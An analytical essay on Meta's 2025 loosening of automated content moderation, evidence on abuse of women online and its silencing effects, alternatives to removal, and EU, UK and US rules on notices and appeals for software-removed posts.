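*Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) transcribes the video in which Meta's chief executive announced changes to its filters. The filters had previously scanned for any violation of the rules. From January 2025, they would look for illegal and high-severity violations, and Meta would act on less severe ones only after somebody reported the post. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in exchange for fewer wrongful removals.

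Raising a threshold lowers recall by an amount that depends on the classifier. Ending the scan for a kind of violation cuts recall to zero for unreported posts of that kind, however obvious the violation. According to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026), Meta cut back its scanning for violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment. Gender-based hate speech falls under all three.

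The threshold change is an imperfect natural experiment. Meta announced at the same time that it would loosen its hate speech rules and resume recommending political posts, so no result can be attributed to the threshold alone.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong, leaving aside mass spam attacks. Meta then audited its automated systems, turned off those that erred too often, raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required more than one layer of review. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

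It is unclear how Meta counted its mistakes, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) noted. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes anyway. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly, and later removes 40, 4 of them wrongly. Its mistakes fall by 73%, but its precision rises only from 85% to 90%.

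Facebook's removals for hateful conduct fell much further than Meta's estimated error rate would explain. They went from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the next quarter, which Engadget reports was the lowest figure since 2018, and to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a 79% drop overall. If the whole drop came from avoiding mistakes, about four in five of the old removals must have been wrong. Meta estimated that one or two in ten were, though that estimate covered all its rules and the rate for hate speech may have been higher.

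In July 2026 an Australian royal commission asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, for a plausible explanation of the drop. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* quotes his reply: "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate." Good accepted that some violating posts may stay up because nobody reports them, and said Meta was watching this closely. He also said a reason for the policy change was that Jewish users had told him Meta's systems were removing their posts against antisemitism.

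The new approach works only if people report abuse and Meta acts on the reports, and neither is assured. Automated removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). When ADL's researchers reported hateful and extremist posts on Instagram, the platform left 93% of them up, according to The Jerusalem Post. ADL chose the posts, and Meta may not have considered all of them violations, but a 7% removal rate is low for a system that depends on reports.

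Meta's automated removals fell by about half over the first six months, less than campaigners' worst forecast. In early 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* had warned that Meta might halt 97% of its enforcement in areas such as hate speech and bullying.

### Did people see more abuse?

Meta's main measure of what it misses is prevalence, which *Prevalence* (2025) defines as the estimated share of all views that were views of violating content. A prevalence of 0.07% means that 7 of every 10,000 views were of a post that broke the rule. Meta estimates it by having people label a random sample of views, which makes it much better evidence of misses than the proactive rate, the share of removed posts that Meta found before anyone reported them. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) conceded that the proactive rate, then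 over 97% for hate speech, "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

Most prevalence figures barely moved after January 2025. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in the same quarter and reached 0.19–0.20% by the third. Meta attributed the second-quarter increase to its own changes to reduce mistakes, the clearest acknowledgement in its reports that fewer false positives had led to more misses. It attributed the third-quarter increase mainly to new training for the reviewers who label the samples.

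Meta says the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. That is probably true, but the measure leaves out a good deal. Labellers apply the rules in force at the time, so a post that compares women to property stops counting if Meta has decided to permit it. Prevalence also excludes private messages, where much harassment of women takes place. It counts views, so a rape threat that only its target reads adds one view to billions. For bullying, Meta counts only cases that a labeller can judge without deeper context.

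### Abuse of members of Congress

The most detailed outside evidence comes from a June 2026 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter moderation. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change, and sorted the comments with OpenAI models. CCDH's headline finding was that abusive comments had tripled and violent threats had quadrupled.

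The counts below come from Ynetnews and Security Management. Each percentage is a count divided by the total number of comments, which rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million.

| | Before | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
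| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |

Most of the tripling comes from the growth in comments, which Ynetnews links to Meta's decision to recommend political posts again. As a share of comments, bullying did not change, but threats rose by about two-thirds and hateful conduct by about 70%. For the lawmakers, the counts matter more than the shares, because a woman in Congress has to deal with every threat she gets, however many civil comments surround it. Security Management notes that women were often targets of gendered slurs and sexualised remarks.

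The study has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of Meta's changes from that of a new and divisive presidency. CCDH reports an accuracy of about 79% after checking by hand. That figure presumably covers only the comments the models had flagged, since abuse was at around 1% and a 21% error rate across all comments would have produced far more errors than there were abusive comments. If about a fifth of the flags were wrong in both periods, the totals are too high but the trend still holds.

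eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports the response of Meta's spokesman, who said that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased in 2025. Both findings can be right, because prevalence is an average over everything people look at on Facebook, while CCDH looked only at replies to 100 politicians, where abuse could rise steeply without noticeably changing the average.

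Some of those comments were clear misses. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* describes gendered and racist abuse of lawmakers, including Representative Jasmine Crockett of Texas, that Meta had not taken down. Ynetnews reports that many of the comments CCDH cited disappeared shortly before the study came out. If Meta removed them, they broke even its looser rules, and Meta had left them up until someone else found them.

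## Does removing misogynistic speech protect free expression or reduce it?

Removal can do either, depending on the post. Removing a rape threat may keep its target in the debate, and few people would defend the threat as a contribution to it, but removing a woman's account of that threat silences her further. For the many posts in between, the answer depends on whether the abuse or the removals suppress more speech. Researchers have studied the effect of abuse on speech far more than the effect of removals.

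### What women say they do

In 2020 UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists surveyed women journalists about online violence. Thirty percent said they responded by censoring themselves on social media, and 20% had withdrawn from all online interaction. Another response, reported by 38%, was to become less visible, for instance by asking to come off air or using a pseudonym. Four percent had quit their jobs and 2% had left journalism.

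Julie Posetti, the lead researcher on that survey, ran a similar one for UN Women in late 2025 that included activists, human rights defenders and writers. It asked about "online violence", which covers hate speech but also threats, surveillance, deepfakes and the publication of home addresses. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 641 women in 119 countries. The women picked their reactions to online violence from a list, and 41% chose "I self-censor on social media". Among writers and other public communicators, the figure was 50%.

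Among journalists the share was 45%, up from 30% in 2020. Neither sample was random. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance between two random samples, but the researchers sent the survey through professional networks and relied on recipients to pass it on, and the two surveys reached largely different women. Women who have suffered serious abuse also have more reason to finish a long questionnaire about it. Posetti and colleagues say that the results are not generalizable.

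The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence hardly changed between 2020 (73%) and 2025 (75%), according to *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier brief from the same survey. However, the share who linked offline attacks or harassment to online violence rose from 20% to 42%. Abuse may have become more frightening without becoming more widespread, which would explain why more women hold back, but so would a change in who answered the survey.

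Some of the pressure to withdraw comes from the police. A quarter of the women had reported abuse to the police. Of those, 24% said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects.

Politicians report similar reactions. Bergia and Weinberg (2026), in *When the public turns hostile*, surveyed 519 members of parliament for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the organization of national parliaments. In the five countries they studied closely, 76% of women and 68% of men reported violence by the public, most of it online. Only 115 of the 3,390 members selected for a separate worldwide survey answered. Of these, 33 had considered avoiding public statements, 20 had considered not running again, and seven had considered changing a vote out of fear. These figures do not show how many members took the steps they had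 considered.

These answers are good evidence that abuse makes many women hold back, and they record women's decisions not to post, which no platform's data can show. They do not show how common withdrawal is among all women, how much less these women post, or whether moderation would bring anyone back. A woman who has been stalked offline may stay quiet even if every abusive comment is removed.

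### Do women who are attacked post less?

*Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections* (2024) covers 10 million tweets that mentioned 445 women running for office. A classifier labelled 2.7% of them misogynistic. The researchers compared the number of misogynistic tweets each candidate received in one week with the number of tweets she wrote the next week. An increase of one standard deviation in misogynistic tweets was associated with a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations in the candidate's own tweets.

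The true effect may be smaller. The estimate uses only weeks in which a candidate's activity differed from her usual pattern, and only the 143 candidates who received at least five misogynistic tweets a week. Campaign events could also produce this result. A candidate who appears in a televised debate attracts more abuse that week, and she may tweet less the following week because the debate is over. The study included no male candidates for comparison.

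In Germany, toxic replies also reduced posting, but not mainly by women. Belschner's *Online toxicity and political equality* describes a study of 875,028 public Twitter messages between citizens and candidates in the 2021 election. Candidates who steadily received toxic replies tweeted less afterwards, particularly right-wing candidates and those who had been toxic themselves, so a moderator might welcome some of the decline. Women did not receive more toxic public replies than men. However, Belschner warns that the data include only people who posted and then stopped, and that women who expect abuse may never start posting.

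Abuse also doesn't seem to drive American women out of office. In *Toll of Trolls*, Jarman followed the careers of 1,247 state legislators over four elections. Women received nearly twice as much gendered hostility on Twitter as men, but they were less likely than men to leave office in connection with online hostility and more often responded by running for a different office. Jarman suggests a selection effect, in which only women willing to put up with abuse run. If she is right, abuse mostly silences women before they run for office, and a study of legislators cannot detect that.

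The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the argument for removal. Abuse reduces the speech of some women, probably including many who never appear in the data, but none of these studies tested whether removing abuse restores that speech. Removal also can't undo the harm of a threat that its target has already read, so the argument is strongest for abuse that software blocks before the target sees it.

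### Dignity and silencing

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's argument for restricting hate speech doesn't depend on how many more posts women would write without it. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he argues that members of a decent society need assurance that others accept them as equals, so that they can go to work or walk down the street without having to think about whether they are accepted. Public messages that portray a group as less than human damage that assurance and let other people who hate the group know that they are not alone. Waldron wants to protect this basic social standing, which he calls dignity, rather than people's feelings, so he would not restrict speech that is only offensive.

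Waldron's distinction works for the easy example posts but not the hard ones. "Women are too kind for politics" denies women equal standing in one part of life, but it does so as a polite opinion, far from the vilification he has in mind. His argument also suits posters and leaflets, which everyone in a town can see, better than a personalized feed. But a woman who finds hundreds of degrading comments under her own photograph may lose her assurance of equal standing faster than she would from seeing a poster.

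The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to hate speech laws on democratic grounds. He argued that a law against discrimination is legitimate even for the people who opposed it, because they had a chance to speak against it. Silencing them weakens the claim that they must obey. Waldron replies that hate speech laws usually leave opponents a civil way to make their case, and that some questions of equality are settled enough for the loss of legitimacy to be small. That reply works well for the question of whether women are property, but much less well for the open question of who may compete in women's sports.

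Rae Langton's argument, in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), is that some speech prevents other people from speaking at all. She builds on J. L. Austin's idea that people do things with words, such as promising, warning or refusing. She distinguishes three ways to silence someone:

- Intimidation can stop her from uttering the words.
- She can speak but fail to have the effect she wants, because nobody is persuaded or nobody obeys.
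- She can utter the right words, but her audience doesn't recognize what she is doing with them. An actor who sees a real fire and shouts a warning from the stage has this problem, since the audience takes it as part of the play.

Langton argued that pornography can teach men not to recognize a woman's "no" as a refusal. The surveys of journalists describe the first kind of silencing, but the third kind can also happen online. If years of posts have taught readers that women who report harassment are attention seekers, they will take a woman's report as a performance.

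Daniel Jacobson objected in 1995 that freedom of speech doesn't include a right to be understood. If it did, the state would have to police how people interpret one another. Langton and Jennifer Hornsby answered that free speech matters because people can do things with words, so a society that makes those acts impossible takes away part of that freedom. Even if they are right, deleting a single post does little to change what an audience has learned from thousands of others. Langton's argument therefore supports acting against widespread patterns of abuse more than it supports removing individual comments.

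### Counterspeech and the misuse of bans

Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues against hate speech bans in *HATE: Why We Should Resist It with Free Speech, Not Censorship* (2018). She would let the state punish speech that directly causes specific, imminent and serious harm, such as true threats, targeted harassment and incitement to violence. For everything else, she recommends counterspeech. She worries mainly that "hate speech" has no clear definition, so those who enforce a ban have wide discretion, and they tend to use it against people with little power.

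In 1992 Canada's Supreme Court upheld the country's obscenity law on the ground that degrading pornography harms women, an argument some feminists had made to the court. Within weeks, Toronto police seized a lesbian magazine from a gay bookshop, and a court later convicted the shop. The feminists Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin replied that Canadian customs officers had been seizing gay and lesbian material for years before the ruling. The new reasoning did not prevent the seizures, though it may not have caused them.

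Women who would benefit from enforcement also worry that it could be misused. Respondents in Posetti's survey warned that people in power could abuse cyber laws. Facebook's removal of "men are scum" under a rule meant to protect everyone equally is the closest parallel on platforms.

Reddit's bans are harder to interpret. In 2020 the site closed many communities, including a gender-critical feminist forum. A critic could say Reddit used a rule against hate to target feminists. But *Beyond Fish and Bicycles* (2023) compared 14 women's forums on Reddit and found that the gender-critical and "femcel" (female incel) forums were the most toxic. After the bans, both groups moved to their own sites, where attacks on people's identity rose.

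Bans can also make a platform less toxic overall while making some of its users more toxic. *The Great Ban* (2024) reports that 15.6% of core users left Reddit after it closed their communities, and that those who stayed were less toxic as a group than those who left. However, most of the remaining users whose behaviour changed substantially became more toxic. This evidence concerns closing whole communities, which is much more drastic than removing one post.

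Critics of Strossen usually reply that counterspeech puts the work on the people under attack. A councillor who receives 300 abusive comments in an evening can't rebut them all, and abuse that frightens people into silence reduces counterspeech. Strossen's response is that bystanders and officials should do more of the rebutting. Her argument is mainly about the law, whereas a platform that removes a comment doesn't fine or jail anyone. That difference matters less to a user whose livelihood or audience depends on one platform.

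### What happens to people who lose posts

Opponents of removal argue that it also makes people withdraw, because those who lose a post, or see others lose theirs, start avoiding the subject. The best measurement comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023), which studied 412 million Facebook comments. It compared comments that scored just above the threshold for automatic action with those just below it. These comments are nearly alike, so any difference in what the commenters do next probably comes from the software's action.

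People whose comments the software deleted broke fewer rules afterwards. They also commented less at first, but that drop faded sooner than the drop in rule-breaking. The researchers conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. Hiding a comment had only small effects, which could have been due to chance.

This is evidence against a large general chilling effect, but it doesn't settle whether wrongful removals have one. The study averages over everyone near the threshold, including many who had broken a rule. It also counts comments regardless of subject, so a woman who switches from writing about sexual violence to writing about gardening would appear undeterred in the data.

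In a survey by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, conservative, transgender and Black users reported losing posts and accounts more often than others. Conservatives often said platforms had removed their posts as offensive or as misinformation. Trans users described losing posts that followed the rules but were treated as adult content, posts about trans issues, and posts criticizing a dominant group such as men. Black users often described losing posts about racism.

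These are also self-reports, with the same weaknesses as the journalists' answers. People who lost a post may misjudge whether it broke a rule, and those with a grievance are more likely to describe it. The two sets of surveys deserve similar weight as evidence that speech is being suppressed, but neither shows how much. In the Oversight Board's case from Sweden, the effect was direct, because the user's strike stopped her from making live videos whether or not she felt discouraged.

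### Is there a trade-off at all?

Khan, the UN's Special Rapporteur, says there can be "no trade-off" between women's safety and their free speech, according to Justice for Journalists, a foundation that investigates attacks on the press. UN News (2021) reported her view that laws and discriminatory policies suppress women's voices directly, while social attitudes do so indirectly. She therefore objects both to states that leave women unprotected and to states that restrict what women may say.

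Khan is right that the two rights support each other in principle. Women need freedom from threats to speak freely, and they need free speech to expose those threats. Some measures protect both rights, such as prosecuting stalkers or fixing a rule that treats quoted abuse as abuse. But a platform with an imperfect classifier still faces a trade-off each time it sets a threshold, and a low threshold will silence some of the women it protects. A better classifier or a different tool would ease that conflict.

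### Tools other than deletion

In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) randomly assigned Twitter users who were about to post something offensive to see either a prompt to reconsider or no prompt. Those who saw prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets. Part of the drop came from prompted users writing fewer offensive tweets later on, and their prompted tweets also drew fewer offensive replies.

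Six percent is a small effect. If it carried over to the earlier example of a platform with 10,000 violating comments, prompts would prevent about 600, compared with the 5,000 that the high threshold would remove. But prompts would not remove any permitted comments. They are also unlikely to deter someone who means to threaten a woman, so they work better alongside removing threats than in place of it.

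Counterspeech also has measurable but small effects. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment*, replied to 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Some replies appealed to empathy for the people under attack, others used humour, and others warned that friends or family might see the post. Only the empathetic replies worked consistently. Compared with a control group that received no reply, users who received them deleted more of their earlier xenophobic tweets (by 0.2 standard deviations) and wrote fewer new ones over the next four weeks (by 0.1 standard deviations).

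This may not carry over to misogyny, particularly if a woman sends the reply and the author wanted to provoke her. A platform would also find it hard to protect counterspeech automatically. Guest and colleagues found that trained annotators, before discussion, agreed on what counted as counterspeech with a kappa of only 0.18. Strict removal can interfere with counterspeech, because classifiers often mistake replies that quote hateful claims for hate speech.

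A platform can also reduce a post's distribution instead of removing it. One experiment on an Indian video-sharing platform went further and replaced the recommendation algorithm with a random selection of posts for some users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports that these users saw 27% fewer toxic posts. They also spent less time on the platform and shared fewer toxic posts in total, but a larger proportion of the posts they shared were toxic. People who wanted such content evidently searched for it. A platform that demotes only abusive posts would disrupt users less, but its classifier would make the same mistakes as it does when removing posts.

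With a user-controlled filter, each person decides what to hide from her own feed or replies. The author can still speak and others can still listen, so a mistake does far less harm than a wrongful removal, and a woman can choose a lower threshold than a platform would risk applying to everyone. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested something similar with a browser extension that hid toxic content from volunteers for six weeks. The volunteers' own posts became less toxic, but they also spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, which gives companies a reason not to offer strong filters.

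Filters also have drawbacks for the women who use them. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) surveyed 116 people who had experienced abuse. About two-thirds of the women had blocked someone and 39% had muted someone, rates similar to the men's, but women were significantly more likely to unfollow their abusers. A few participants also removed distant contacts who had done nothing to them. Protecting themselves this way shrinks their audience, one of the harms filters are supposed to prevent. A filter also hides a threat from the woman being threatened but not from people who might act on it.

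The tools differ in whether the post remains available and in whether its author can tell that the platform has acted.

| Tool | Who can still see the post | Does the author know? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before posting | Everyone, if the author goes ahead | Yes |
| Counterspeech | Everyone | Yes |
| Warning screen | Anyone who clicks through | Usually |
| User-controlled filter | Everyone except the people who filter it out | Usually not |
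| Reduced distribution | Few people, mostly those who look for it | Often not |
| Removal | Nobody | Usually |

Prompts and counterspeech let the author decide whether to keep a post up, and filters let each reader decide whether to see it. Reduced distribution leaves neither of them in control of who sees the post, although anyone with the link can still read it. It is a reasonable step for a doubtful post while a moderator reviews it, as long as the author is told. Without notice, the author cannot challenge the restriction. A woman whose post about her abuser reaches 40 people instead of 4,000 may conclude that nobody cared.

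## What must a platform do when software removes a post?

In the EU, a platform must tell the author that it has removed her post and why, and disclose whether it used software in the decision. It must also let her complain, and it may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. She can then go to an outside body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. British law requires a complaints procedure but no outside review. US federal law requires neither an explanation nor an appeal.

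The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets the EU's rules and has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. In the third example post, a woman copies out abuse she has received. The rules would apply if Facebook's software removed her post as hateful conduct, although the policy lets users quote abuse to condemn it.

### The notice and its reasons

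Facebook must send her a statement of reasons, which has to cover:

- the restriction, and where and for how long it applies
- the facts behind the decision, including whether somebody reported the post
- whether software found the post, and whether software took part in the decision
- the law or platform rule that the post broke, and why
- the ways she can challenge the decision

A platform must also explain its decision when it demotes a post, so it may not cut the author's audience from 4,000 people to 40 without telling her. The explanation nearly always cites the platform's own rules. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

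The reasons must be as specific as reasonably possible, which still allows standard wording. If the platform told her only that her post "goes against our rules on hateful conduct", she would not know that the software had treated the quoted words as her own. An LLM could write a more detailed explanation, but Muti and colleagues found that models often gave a wrong reason for a correct label.

Platforms also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026 it held 3.8 billion statements from the previous six months, 43% of them about fully automated decisions. That share is weak evidence about hate speech, because two of the three most common grounds were unsafe products and missing consumer information.

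Platforms also don't reliably disclose when software made the decision. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from eight large platforms with the platforms' own summary reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their summary reports described extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as free of automation, yet reported taking them on the day users posted the content. If Facebook's notices match its database entries, the woman would not learn that software alone had removed her post.

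### The complaint

A user whose post is removed has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means" (quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). If the complaint shows that the post broke no rule, the platform must restore it without undue delay.

The law sets no minimum time for a person to spend on a complaint and does not forbid that person from seeing the software's decision first. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025, gives a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints on Facebook and Instagram. A fast answer helps the post's author, but the review itself took even less time. Social Media Today reports that Meta has since cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 to about 5,900.

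The same Meta report shows what happened to removals under each policy.

| Facebook policy | Posts and comments removed | Removed by automation | Complaints | Complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| Adult nudity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
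| All policies | 23,800,120 | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% |

The low restoration rate for hateful conduct may mean that Meta's removals were more accurate in that category, or that reviewers repeated the original mistake, as they did four times with the Swedish video about an abusive relationship. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct. By contrast, Meta reversed its decision in 46% of the 9,516 complaints it received about demotion for hateful conduct.

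The number of restored posts also understates the number of errors, because many authors never complain. The 22,804 restored posts are 2.5% of all hateful conduct removals. If every author had complained and Meta had restored the same 12%, the total would have been about 107,000. People who believe a removal was wrong are more likely to complain, so the true number of errors probably lies between these two numbers, assuming the reviewers judged correctly.

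In October 2025 the European Commission objected that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or add evidence. When a woman appeals the removal of a post that quoted her abuser, that explanation is the most useful evidence. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to improve its complaint and reporting systems legally binding and gave it four months to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta promised that people would be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content within two clicks. It previously took 11 to 20, according to the Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

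### The outside body

If Facebook rejects her complaint, the woman can take it to any dispute body that a national regulator has certified. Of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe has the most detailed figures on hate speech. It handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms, and is free for users. It asks the platform for the post and judges whether the platform followed its own rules in its decision.

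Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre disagreed with platforms in 35 of the 77 cases (45%) where they had removed a post as hate speech and the centre could review it. It disagreed in 1,006 of the 1,433 cases (70%) where platforms had left up a post reported as hate speech. For posts left up, it disagreed most often with TikTok (83%) and least often with YouTube (58%).

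These figures are not the platforms' error rates, because people bring the disputes they expect to win and 77 cases is very few compared with the 923,388 removals on Facebook alone in half a year. Organisations that campaign against hate speech also submitted posts in bulk. Three of them account for more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes over content left up, and their cases mostly concerned ethnic and religious hatred. The figures do show that experts who review disputed posts often disagree with the platforms, about both removed posts and posts left up.

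The woman's case would probably not get that far. In about two-thirds of its decisions on removed content, the centre never received the post and found for the user by default. Such a decision does not require the platform to restore anything. Decisions took 65 days on average, and platforms seldom told the centre whether they had carried them out. After more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' disputes, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had followed.

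Some platforms act on the centre's decisions. After TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, the centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok reported that it had carried out the decision. If a platform refuses, the user can still go to court at her own risk and expense.

### Published error rates

Large platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, broken down by EU language. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures for the second half of 2025.

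| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| X | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

Facebook's perfect accuracy means little because violations are rare, and its recall of 0.52 means that its software missed about half of them. YouTube's recall would mean that its software caught about one violation in 670. YouTube may have calculated recall differently, in which case its figure can't be compared with the others.

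The figures also cover all rules together, from spam to terrorism, so they do not give an error rate for hate speech, let alone misogyny. Only four of the eight platforms reported figures by language, and X covered just seven of the EU's 24 official languages.

For the first half of 2025, Meta published a different measure, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The share was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for Facebook posts it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and German at 18.5%. Every language is above the combined figure, probably because that figure also counts bulk actions such as closing fake accounts. Meta cautions that some of the posts it restored had not been removed by mistake, and that it never reverses some mistakes. A high rate in one language could therefore mean that the software makes more mistakes in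 that language or that its users complain more.

### Two court rulings on filters

The DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor everything users post. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, both issued before the DSA applied, show what filtering a state may require within that limit.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), a Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then leader of the Greens in Austria's parliament, a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". Austrian courts found the post unlawful. The Court of Justice held that a national court may order a platform to remove identical posts, whoever wrote them. The order may also cover reworded posts if their message is essentially the same and the platform can find them with automated tools, without making its own legal assessment. It may apply worldwide, within the limits of international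 law.

The ruling allows matching, which is much narrower than classification. A filter can look for the politician's name together with the condemned insult, but it can't determine whether a new insult is equally unlawful. Matching still doesn't account for context. If a court condemned the abusive message that the woman received, a filter looking for identical text would find her post too, because she copied the message word for word.

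*Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) concerned a 2019 copyright directive that requires large video and file-sharing platforms to do their best to block uploads of works that rights holders have identified. Poland argued that this forces platforms to filter users' speech. The court agreed that the rule restricts free expression but upheld it because of its safeguards. It held that a filter which "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would violate the right to free expression. Users must remain able to quote, criticise and parody protected works. As in the Austrian case, platforms need not block content if they would have to assess its legality for themselves.

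The reasoning rests on freedom of expression, not on anything specific to copyright, so it probably also limits hate speech laws. Misogyny is harder to filter than copyright infringement because there is no reference file to compare uploads with, and whether a post is unlawful often depends on intent and context. A state that ordered platforms to block all gender-based incitement at upload would require the assessment that the court said they need not make. The judges did not say how many mistakes would be too many. Both rulings also concern filters that the state requires, whereas most hate speech filters enforce platforms' own rules. For those filters, the DSA requires platforms only to apply their rules with due regard to users' fundamental rights.

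### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, reduce it, and take it down swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Platforms must give priority to certain offences, including threats to kill, stalking, harassment and sharing intimate images without consent. The priority offences also include stirring up hatred over race, religion or sexual orientation, but not over sex.

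The Act gives more detail than the DSA on how to judge legality. A platform should treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the speaker's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. A classifier that uses only the post's text will often lack that information. The woman in the example could use the complaints procedure that every platform must run, and the platform would have to reverse a mistaken removal. But the Act has no general ban on settling complaints by software alone, and no equivalent of the EU's dispute bodies.

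In November 2025 Ofcom published guidance on the safety of women and girls, covering misogynistic abuse, coordinated pile-ons, stalking and image-based abuse. Part of it explains how to meet platforms' existing duties under the Act, and the rest is voluntary. *Misogyny by Design* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) lists voluntary measures including adding friction before users share abusive content, diversifying recommendations and no longer paying people for abusive behaviour. A platform may lawfully ignore these suggestions if it meets its duties in some other way.

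A year later Ofcom began consulting on a new, binding duty for platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Brazil allows only two hours. Its decree, in force since July 2026, also requires platforms to look for signs of coordinated harassment and limit its reach even if the victim has not complained. The rule covers group attacks that software misses when it judges one post at a time, but it leaves platforms to decide what counts as coordination.

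### The United States

American law gives the woman no comparable rights. The First Amendment restrains the government and protects a platform's own choices about what to publish. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also shields platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts and good-faith removals.

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws requiring large platforms to give reasons for individual removals. One federal appeals court held that having to explain millions of decisions under threat of heavy fines would probably discourage platforms from moderating. Another accepted the Texas version as a demand for factual information. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts in *Moody v. NetChoice*. An EU-style statement of reasons is therefore constitutionally doubtful in the United States, but the question is open.

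Congress has been more willing to require platforms to remove posts than to restore them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request and gives the person who posted them no right of appeal. Copyright law is more balanced because a user can send a counter-notice and often get the material back.

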